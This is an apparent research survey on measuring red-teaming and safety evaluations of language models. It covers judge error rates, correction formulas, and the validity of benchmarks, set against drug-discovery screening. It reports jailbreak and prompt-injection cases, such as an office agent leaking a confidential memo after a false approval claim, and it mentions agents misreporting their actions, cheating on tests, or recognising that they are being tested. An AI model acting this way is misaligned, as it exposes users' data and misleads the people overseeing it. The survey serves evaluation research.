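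Such checks can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an attack in AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, meant to make an agent forward all unread emails. If the agent forwards all but one, the benchmark records the attack as failed. To catch such mistakes, *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has a language model review each checking script for likely false positives and false negatives.

### How often judges agree with people

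Some of the best published figures for a judge's agreement with people come from easy cases. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had three people label 100 replies, and the majority labelled 49 of them harmful. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 96 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92. The three people also agreed with each other almost perfectly, so the sample contained few borderline replies.

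A judge's false positives and false negatives offset each other in the total, so a total can look accurate even when many individual judgments are wrong. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe, so they disagreed on at least 14 replies and possibly many more. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only four percentage points.

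The multilingual study also had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade about 3,150 replies from one model. It describes the differences between the two judges as minor, since the shares of replies they marked unsafe differed by about two percentage points. But most replies were safe, so the gap is larger relative to the number marked unsafe. One judge marked 417 replies unsafe and the other marked 478, which is 15% more. In Korean, the counts were 34 and 49.

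Agreement tends to be worse on replies to unfamiliar attacks or from unfamiliar models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pair of model and attack. It found that judges that do well on ordinary harmful text may do worse on the distorted text that attacks can produce, and that judges validated on one model do worse on others. In *MultiBreak*, two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the verdicts of several judges were only moderately correlated, and it warns against treating the attack success rate from any single judge as the true rate.

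Judges can also do badly outside safety testing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people identified.

A judge's overall accuracy is of little use for predicting how it will perform in a search. Wei and colleagues report 89% accuracy for the detector in their red-teaming system, but if 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that labels every reply harmless is 95% accurate. Researchers have to measure the true positive and false positive rates separately, and both depend on a clear definition of harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies, which try to make models comply with harmful requests, seldom give one.

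### When most alarms are false

Noumi and colleagues assume that the string-matching judges supplied with most red-teaming programs catch about 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. Later in the paper, they call these figures illustrative and explain that they had no labelled data to measure them with. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same error rates, also as an illustration.

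Suppose a search tests 10,000 prompts with such a judge, and 1% of them cause a real failure. The judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so about 3% of the 3,060 flagged replies are real failures. If it flagged 1% of harmless replies instead of 30%, about 48% of the flagged replies would be real failures, as in the earlier example of rare good candidates.

The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. An alarm multiplies the odds of a real failure by this ratio. The table compares the two assumed judges with two measured ones.

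| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Real alarms, 1% base rate | Real alarms, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed string matcher | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-4 on clear-cut replies | 96% | 4% | 24 | 20% | 56% |
| Assumed stricter judge | 90% | 1% | 90 | 48% | 83% |
| Program checking tool calls | 95.3% | 0.7% | 136 | 58% | 88% |

The GPT-4 row uses the 100 replies described above. The published scores imply two false positives and two false negatives. At a base rate of 1%, four out of five alarms from this judge would be false, despite its 96% accuracy. With only two errors among 51 harmless replies, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. The last row comes from *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, which rebuilt the scorer for the MCPTox benchmark and compared it with the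 published labels on 203 cases. Those labels may also contain errors.

When most replies in a set are harmless, the share that a judge flags puts a rough upper limit on its false positive rate. A judge that wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies would flag about 30% of such a set. In Lee and colleagues' search for offensive replies, the classifier flagged 0.8% of the exchanges that started from random questions in the largest pool. Its false positive rate on those exchanges therefore cannot have been much above 0.8%, far below the assumed 30%. The rate may have been higher on the stranger inputs that the search later selected.

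### Adding a second judge

Researchers can run a second judge on only the replies that the first one flagged. If the two judges make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. Noumi and colleagues combine the string matcher above, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, with a second judge that catches 85% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, for a ratio of 8.5. The combined ratio is $3 \times 8.5 = 25.5$.

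At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 attempts include 50 real failures. The first judge flags 45 of these and 285 harmless replies. The second keeps about 38 of the 45 failures and 28 or 29 of the 285 harmless replies, so the share of flagged replies that are real failures rises from 14% to 57%. But the two judges together find 76% of the failures, while the first alone finds 90%.

The gain from a second judge vanishes if both judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the second judge copies the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. In the copied cases, every reply the first judge flagged stays flagged, including those it flagged by mistake.

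| Share of verdicts copied | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms, 5% base rate | 57% | 42% | 30% | 21% | 14% |
| Real alarms, 1% base rate | 20% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

At a 5% base rate, the gain from a second judge falls by about a third if it copies a tenth of the first judge's verdicts. If it copies all of them, it adds running costs but no gain. Two prompts to the same language model are likely to share many errors, so Noumi and colleagues advise using a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first judge has no access to. They had not yet followed this advice in their own product, where the second judge was still a simple rule-based scorer.

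Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the accuracy of a panel of nine language models with what nine independent judges would achieve, and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no improvement. A standard formula shows why. If any two of $n$ judges have errors with correlation $r$, the panel is worth

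$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and $r = 0.39$, this is 2.2, and it can never exceed $1/r$, or about 2.6, however many judges join. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Correcting an observed rate

A researcher may only need to know how often a model fails, without knowing which alarms are real. If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to work back from the share of replies it flags. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate and $p$ the share of replies flagged. Then

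$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If the 90% and 30% judge flags 33% of replies, the corrected failure rate is $(0.33-0.30)/0.60$, or 5%.

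The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, with a TPR above its FPR, and its estimates become unstable when the two are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the estimate grows with $1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2$. At a true failure rate of 1%, the same judge flags 30.6% of replies. With 1,000 replies, this share has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which rises to 2.4 points after dividing by the 0.6 difference between TPR and FPR. A typical 95% interval around an estimate of 1% would run from about −4% to 6%, so the researcher could not tell whether the model ever fails.

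This calculation treats the judge's error rates as exact, but they are estimated from a sample of human labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs taken from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. That gives a false positive rate of about 3%, but because it is based on only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. If the judge accepts 5% of a new set of pairs, the corrected rate is about 2% if the false positive rate is 3%, but below zero if it is 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study resamples both the labelled and the new data when calculating confidence intervals. It also sets negative estimates to zero.

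With even fewer labels, the correction is useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the false positive rate on one catalogue from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates there were negative. No correction can recover failures when the judge flags nothing, as happened in one batch in *Catching One in Five* where people confirmed 23 defects.

Counting unscored replies as failed attacks also biases the results. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming program, does this with errors and blocked replies, among others. Suppose 30% of successful attacks and 5% of unsuccessful ones go unscored. The judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 30% false positive rate then has effective rates of 63% and 28.5%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.2. The model looks safer than it is, especially if providers tend to block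 the most harmful replies. Noumi and colleagues therefore report unscored replies as a separate category, and *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) also treats timeouts and failed starts as inconclusive.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled replies as on the replies under study. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Attacks on two systems succeed equally often, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it flags 46% of one system's replies and 60% of the other's. The error rates below follow from these numbers.

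| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

Estimating one pair of error rates from a mixture of both systems' replies would make the comparison worse, because the correction divides the false gap by 0.6, which increases it from 14 points to 23. If both systems had a true success rate of 1%, the judge would flag 17% of A's replies and 31% of B's, almost all of them wrongly.

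A judge's error rate can depend on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks add meaningless characters to a request. The model may then produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance, which makes the attack appear more effective than it is.

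The remedy is to have people label replies from each model under each type of attack. This takes many labels when the false positive rate needs to be low. A judge that makes no errors on 300 harmless replies could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%, and comparing eight models with 300 replies each would take 2,400 labels for each attack.

### When attack success rates can be compared

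Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Even a perfect judge satisfies only part of the second condition.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older method called GCG. GCG got one reply to each harmful request, while the new method got 392, eight under each of 49 settings that control word selection. A scoring model then chose the most promising reply for the judge. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The comparison therefore could not show which method worked better for the same number of attempts.

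Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for single replies stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

These results are consistent because very different sets of requests can have the same average success rate. If two requests in ten always succeed and the others never do, the success rate is 20% both for single replies and after 49 attempts. If each of the ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for single replies is also 20%, but after 49 attempts nearly every request has succeeded at least once. Higher temperatures moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one.

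The experiment also compared having the judge choose the best of the 49 replies with having a separate scoring model choose it. In both cases, the judge decided whether the attack had succeeded. The success rate was modestly lower with the separate scorer. The small drop is weak evidence that the successes were real, because the original researchers had trained the scorer and the judge in the same way on similar data, so the two probably share many errors. Judging more replies also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 49 harmless replies 39% of the time.

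Simple repetition is therefore a useful baseline for any attack that makes many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in the other study reached 88% on the same model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean little.

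A test can also be invalid because of its requests. Those 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety, even if the judge correctly identifies every reply that complies.

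### A compliant reply and a completed action

An agent may say that it has sent a file when it hasn't, or send one without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks the action itself. It contains ten existing open-source agent applications, such as an email assistant and a trading agent, with 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario has a program called an oracle that looks for the violation in the application's records. In one scenario, a seller plants instructions in a product review to make a shopping agent email the seller a customer's data, and the oracle searches outgoing emails for that data.

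GreyZone tests red-teaming programs rather than the agents, so it keeps a program's own claims of success apart from the oracle's findings. Zhou and colleagues have so far published two case studies, both with the program Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo posed as a colleague of the coding agent Letta Code and tried to get a secret key. The agent refused to reveal it but agreed to run diagnostic tests, and Promptfoo used the results to justify further requests. After ten messages, the oracle found no secret values in the agent's replies.

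In the other case, an office assistant called Morty could contact a private agent that held a confidential memo about a company takeover. Morty first refused to fetch the memo's contents. In the fourth round, it accepted a false claim that a manager had approved the request, but said it could not find the private agent. A judge reading this reply might have recorded a successful attack, although nothing had leaked. In the fifth round, the attacker told Morty how to message the private agent. Morty obtained the three confidential values and posted them to the group, where the oracle found them.

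These cases show how a cooperative reply can come before the harmful action, but two runs are too few to show how often judges confuse the reply with the action. An oracle also detects only the violation it was written to detect. Letta Code's first reply offered the key's length and the start of its hash, a code calculated from the key. A check for the full key does not count this as disclosure, although a stricter policy might forbid it. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) uses a similar rule, counting an attack as successful only when evidence confirms the intended effect. This avoids false alarms from agents that merely agree to a request, but it excludes harmful actions that an agent attempted and failed to complete.

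## How well the screen predicts what matters

Even a perfectly accurate judge measures only what happened in the test. GreyZone's oracle can confirm that an office assistant leaked a memo in a simulated chat, but the developer wants to know how the assistant will behave in a real office. Drug companies face a similar gap, because a compound that blocks an enzyme in a dish may not help a patient. Scannell and Bosley built a statistical model of how much less effective this gap makes a search.

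During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein later fell tenfold. Yet the research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

### A threshold on a correlated score

In the model, every candidate has a score $g$ on the test and a true value $f$. Across candidates, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the test's predictive validity. The score is the average over many repeats, so noise plays no part yet. A candidate passes if its score reaches a threshold $g_t$, and it is good if its true value reaches a threshold $f_t$. The positive predictive value is then

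$$\text{PPV} = \frac{P(g \ge g_t \ \text{and}\ f \ge f_t)}{P(g \ge g_t)}.$$

Candidates with the same score $g$ have true values that average $\rho g$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho = 0.9$, a candidate that scores three standard deviations above the mean probably has a true value near 2.7, give or take 0.44. If $\rho = 0.3$, the estimate is 0.9, give or take 0.95, and about one such candidate in six is below average.

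The threshold also determines how much screening the search needs. A company that accepts only the top thousandth of candidates has to screen 1,000 for each one that passes, so a strict threshold is practical only if the test is inexpensive. The table uses the formula to show what share of passing candidates are good when 1% of the pool is good.

| Predictive validity | Top 1 in 100 pass | Top 1 in 1,000 pass | Top 1 in 10,000 pass |
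|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 72% | 91% |

Extra screening helps most when the test is already good. Screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the share from 3% to only 6% when the test's validity is 0.2, but from 37% to 91% when it is 0.8.

Suppose a company has a test with a validity of 0.4 and accepts the top thousandth of candidates, and 14% of its choices are good. Screening ten times as many candidates would raise this to 21%, and improving the test's validity to 0.5 would raise it to 23%. Scannell and Bosley did this calculation for pools with 1% and 0.001% good candidates and for screens of up to ten million candidates per pass. Over much of that range, a change of 0.1 in validity mattered more than a tenfold change in the number screened. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss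 a 0.1 difference in validity as experimental noise but regard a tenfold increase in screening as a major advance.

The result applies less well to small searches. In the first column of the table, a test with a validity of 0.4 gives 9%. Improving its validity to 0.5 gives 13%, while screening ten times as many candidates gives 14%. A team limited to a few hundred training runs may therefore gain as much from more runs as from a slightly better test.

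### Several tests in a row

Since a highly valid test is hard to find, a developer might instead require candidates to pass several weaker ones. Scannell and Bosley compared the two approaches for a pool in which the top tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the tenth of the original pool that scores highest on it.

| Tests | Validity of each | Candidates screened per good one found | Share of good candidates found |
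|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 | 71% |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 | 30% |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 | 14% |

A perfect test would find one good candidate for every ten screened. The single test with a validity of 0.9 comes close to this, and its passing group contains a larger share of good candidates than either of the other groups. Four tests with a validity of 0.3 find one good candidate for about every 739 screened, and only 48% of those that pass all four are good.

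These figures assume that the tests correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the true value. As with second judges, passing all the tests is stronger evidence when the tests are less correlated with each other, which is why drug developers combine measures of efficacy with measures of toxicity. But few candidates do well on several unrelated tests, so the search needs a larger pool.

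An extra test can also make the choice worse. Suppose test A has a validity of 0.5, test B has a validity of 0.2, and the two correlate with each other at 0.8. The best prediction of the true value from both scores is

$$\hat f = 0.94\,A - 0.56\,B.$$

The weight on B is negative. If two candidates both score 2 on A, the predicted true value is 1.33 for one that scores 1 on B and 0.78 for one that scores 2. A rule that requires a high score on both tests would reject the first candidate, even though it is the better choice.

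This happens because most of what A and B have in common is unrelated to the true value. A high score on B suggests that a candidate's high score on A comes from this irrelevant factor. The top tenth of candidates on A have an average true value of 0.88. Requiring them to be in the top tenth on B as well removes 44% of them and lowers the average to 0.73.

In general, B's weight is negative when its validity is lower than A's validity times the correlation between the tests, which here is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Scannell and Bosley point out that a new test can agree with an established one without being valid. A developer who checks a new safety benchmark only against older benchmarks could wrongly conclude that it is valid.

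### How noise lowers the correlation

Real test results also contain noise. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) therefore separates the result a researcher observes, the result without noise, and the candidate's true capacity to succeed. These are $y$, $g$ and $f$ in the notation used at the start for noise and mismatch.

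Reliability is the share of the variation in $y$ that comes from real differences in $g$. If the noise is unrelated to the true value, the correlation between one observed result and the true value is

$$\text{corr}(y,f) = \rho\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

Noise in a test's scores lowers their correlation with the true value, an effect known as attenuation. A test with a validity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 correlates with the true value at $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.57. If a single test has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ independent repeats has a reliability of $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$. Four repeats raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the correlation with the true value to 0.72. More repeats bring the correlation closer to its upper limit of 0.8.

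On a fixed budget, testing each candidate more than once means testing fewer candidates. Suppose a team can run 10,000 of these tests and will keep the ten candidates with the best average results.

| Tests per candidate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 |
| Correlation with true value | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average true value of the ten kept | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

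Two to eight repeats work about equally well here. The team could do better by testing every candidate once and repeating the tests only for the leading ones.

Repeating a test adds little when it is already reliable. If a test has a validity of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.9, a single run correlates with the true value at 0.28, and unlimited repeats would raise this only to 0.30.

### How far the argument holds

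The percentages above depend on a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. In the search for offensive replies from BlenderBot, the most offensive inputs caused more than twice as many failures as a normal distribution predicted. The number can also be lower than predicted, for instance if the highest scores come from a fault in the test.

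The value of a 0.1 improvement in validity also depends on how strict the test is. Mellnik and Scannell give an example in which 39% of candidates pass and only about 2% are good enough to earn a profit. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a passing candidate is good by 18%, from roughly 2.8% to 3.3%. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%, because at a validity of 0.8 such a lenient test already passes nearly all the good candidates. High validity is much more valuable in the earlier table, where at most one candidate in 100 passes.

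False positives also do far more harm in some searches than in others. With a validity of 0.2, 6% of the candidates in the top ten-thousandth are good, compared with 1% of the whole pool. A drug company that has to run a clinical trial for each top candidate will lose money on most of them. A red-teaming group that can check 100 prompts in an afternoon will find six failures instead of one, and may be satisfied with the test.

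**Measuring the correlation.** Researchers seldom know $\rho$, the correlation on which the argument depends. To measure it directly, they would need the true values of many candidates, including ones that the test rejected, and drug companies don't run trials on rejected compounds. Scannell and Bosley say that estimates of predictive validity will be educated guesses at best. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), a review by Scannell and others, adds that companies neglect predictive validity partly because it is hard to measure before projects succeed or fail. The problem is worst for diseases with few effective drugs, where better tests would help most. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that researchers studying these diseases have hardly anything they can use to check whether an animal model picks out the right treatments.

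Even when the true values are known, estimating the correlation precisely takes many candidates. If the correlation is about 0.5, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 0.6 with roughly 200 candidates and about 0.2 to 0.7 with 30. Most small studies therefore cannot detect differences of the size that matters in the model.

The share of candidates that pass a screen does not measure how well the screen predicts what matters. In Mellnik and Scannell's example, 39% pass whatever the screen's validity $\rho$, even if it is zero. They also simulate four stages of drug development, with assumed validities between 0.5 and 0.8. A candidate starts with about a 5% chance of being profitable, and one that passes all four stages has a 38% chance. If every validity is zero, just as many candidates pass, but their chance of being profitable stays at about 5%.

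Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research became less productive because disease models that predict well soon lead to successful treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor models. They attribute the rise in drug approvals since about 2012 to better tests for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases. This fits their model, but without measurements of $\rho$ over the decades it remains a hypothesis.

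Higher standards could produce the same decline without any change in the tests. As existing drugs improve, a new one has to be better to be worth selling, so fewer candidates count as good. If good candidates become ten times rarer, the share of passing candidates that are good falls from 23% to 5%, assuming a validity of 0.5 and that the top thousandth pass. In red teaming, fixing a model's common failures also makes failures rarer, so a larger share of the alarms from an unchanged judge will be false.

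### When more screening does help

*DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a computer simulation of drug discovery, appears to offer a strong argument for mass screening. It covers the stage at which chemists turn a weakly active molecule into a promising one. In each round, the program generates variants of the best molecules so far, scores them with an imperfect predictor, then "makes" the most promising ones and measures them exactly. A project succeeds if the program finds a molecule with the required potency, solubility and fat solubility before the budget runs out.

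When projects could make at most 200 molecules, 7% succeeded without the predictor. When the program scored 20 molecules for each one it tested, or about 4,000 in total, 73% succeeded.

The simulation's result is compatible with Scannell and Bosley's argument because its predictor was fairly good. The predictor's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 on a logarithmic scale of potency, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of ten. If the true potencies of the competing molecules also had a standard deviation of 1.0, the predictions would correlate with them at 0.71. At that correlation, the normal model also shows large gains from more screening.

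Retchin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered just as much. With a budget of about 175 molecules, reducing the predictor's error from 2.0 to 0.5 raised the success rate from 8% to 82%. Under the same assumption about the spread of potencies, this reduction raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.89. They also calculated that, if each molecule costs $3,000 to make and test, a prediction pays for itself at a price of up to $1,655 for the more accurate predictor and $114 for the less accurate one. When the predictor's scores were essentially random, more than half the projects failed even with a budget of 1,600 molecules.

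Scannell and Bosley's normal model sorts a fixed pool, while *DrugGym* develops new molecules from the best ones it has tested. This favours screening, because a small gain in one round can lead to further gains in the next. Most automated searches for configurations and prompts work this way too. But the simulated predictor didn't systematically favour any kind of molecule, though a real one may well do so. The "true" potencies came from a program that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, and Retchin and colleagues call such estimates highly imperfect. The simulation therefore can't show how often a potent molecule would help a patient.

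*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes Eve, a laboratory robot that uses a surrogate model in a real screen for drugs against tropical diseases. Eve tests compounds on genetically modified yeast. Some of the yeast cells depend on an enzyme from a parasite, and others on the human version of the same enzyme. A compound is promising if it slows the growth of the cells with the parasite enzyme but not those with the human one. Eve then fits a regression, the surrogate, to the results and uses it to choose further compounds whose predicted effect is high or uncertain.

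Williams and colleagues estimated the savings by testing all 14,400 compounds in a library and then simulating searches with the stored results. They counted the money saved on untested compounds and subtracted the cost of missed hits and extra rounds of testing. In an example search for malaria drugs, stopping after a third to a half of the library was cheapest. They expect the proportion to be smaller for larger libraries.

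This calculation treats the yeast results as the truth. It shows how many yeast tests a surrogate can save, but the surrogate doesn't make the yeast test a better guide to what will help a patient. The comparison with human enzymes probably does make it a better guide, because it removes compounds that are poisonous to all the cells.

Eve's best-known result in that work came from testing a collection of about 1,600 existing drugs one by one, without using the surrogate. The robot found that TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, acts on an enzyme of a malaria parasite. In a separate test on the enzymes themselves, the parasite's version was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the drug as the human one. This confirms the yeast result by a different method, but it is still a long way from a treatment.

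### What is known about tests for AI

Applying the model to AI is an analogy, and the numbers from drug research don't measure the validity of any AI test. For training configurations, researchers have measured something close to $\rho$. *DataDecide* found that small models' scores ranked 80% of dataset pairs in the same order as the scores of models with a billion parameters. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. But this correlation is between two sets of benchmark scores, and the benchmarks may predict a model's usefulness poorly.

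A safety benchmark's scores matter to the extent that they correlate with how safely models behave in use. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead measured how safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models, from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated rank correlations between these scores and the models' results on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher result always meant a safer model.

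| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because its validity also depends on how capability relates to safety. If safety in use were unrelated to capability, ETHICS could correlate with safety at no more than $\sqrt{1-0.82^2}$, or 0.57. If safety and capability correlated at 0.5, its correlation with safety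 could be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.9.

The correlations with capability in the table imply that ETHICS and Sycophancy scores correlate negatively with each other across these models, with a coefficient between −0.97 and −0.13. Someone who picked the model with the best ETHICS score would therefore tend to get one that agrees too readily with its users. Although both are safety benchmarks, at least one must be a poor screen for the property the other measures.

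How a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as what it tests. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. A search that ranked models by Brier score would mostly select accurate ones, whether or not their confidence was well calibrated.

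These correlations may be different within a search. Versions of one model fine-tuned on different data vary much less in capability than the 26 models did. Scores on a benchmark that mostly tracks capability across models might then vary mainly because of noise, or they might reflect real differences in safety that the variation in capability had hidden.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to a direct check. The researchers made three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. The third skipped this stage. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, without any safety training, and ran three kinds of test on them.

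The first kind was multiple-choice questions in which the model picks the better or worse of two actions. The version trained on good behaviour did best, the one without extra documents came next, and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. This is the expected order, but some of the questions had also served as starting points for the training documents. The gaps were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were less similar to the documents.

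The version trained on bad behaviour matched or beat the one without extra documents in all seven chat-based tests, although the multiple-choice questions had ranked it lower. The versions trained on good and bad behaviour did about equally well on five of the seven, and each did better on one of the other two. In the third kind of test, the models acted as agents and had opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks. Their average results did not differ significantly. A developer who screened with the multiple-choice questions would have chosen the version trained on good behaviour, but it would not have behaved measurably better as an agent.

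The difference on the cheap multiple-choice test clearly disappeared on the more realistic agent tests, but three models are too few to estimate $\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant. If the extra documents had no effect on how the models behave as agents, the multiple-choice questions had no difference to predict, and they might still detect larger differences between other models. The agent tests are also simulations, and OpenAI notes that this kind of training could make a model better at recognising tests instead of making it safer.

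Neither Ren and colleagues nor OpenAI estimates how well a safety benchmark predicts behaviour in use. An AI developer could at least measure how well a cheap test predicts a more realistic one, because it can run both on the same models within days or weeks, while a drug company may wait years for trial results. To estimate the correlation between the two tests to within about 0.1, the developer would need about 200 versions of a model, including many that did badly on the cheap test. A search over training configurations produces that many, but developers normally run the realistic test on only the few that did best on the cheap one.

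## Why the best score overstates the best candidate

The candidates that score highest on a quick test are partly good and partly lucky. If a developer tests the winner again, the second score will usually be lower, even though the candidate hasn't changed. This is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it arises even when every estimate is right on average, because picking the highest estimate favours those that happen to be too high.

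### Partly good, partly lucky

We ignore mismatch for now and take a candidate's true value to be the average score it would get over many repeats. Suppose that true values across candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $t$, and that each test adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$.

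Let $m$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of $n$ scores is then, on average,

$$E[\text{winning score}] = m\sqrt{t^2+s^2}.$$

True values account for a share $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of the variance in the scores, which is the test's reliability. Candidates with the same score have true values that average this share of the score. The winner's expected true value is therefore

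$$E[\text{winner's true value}] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\; m\sqrt{t^2+s^2} = \frac{m\,t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}.$$

One study by Anthropic reported the best of roughly 150 methods. With 150 candidates, $m$ is 2.65. If $t = s = 1$, the winning score averages 3.75 and the winner's true value averages 1.87, so on average half of the winning score is due to luck.

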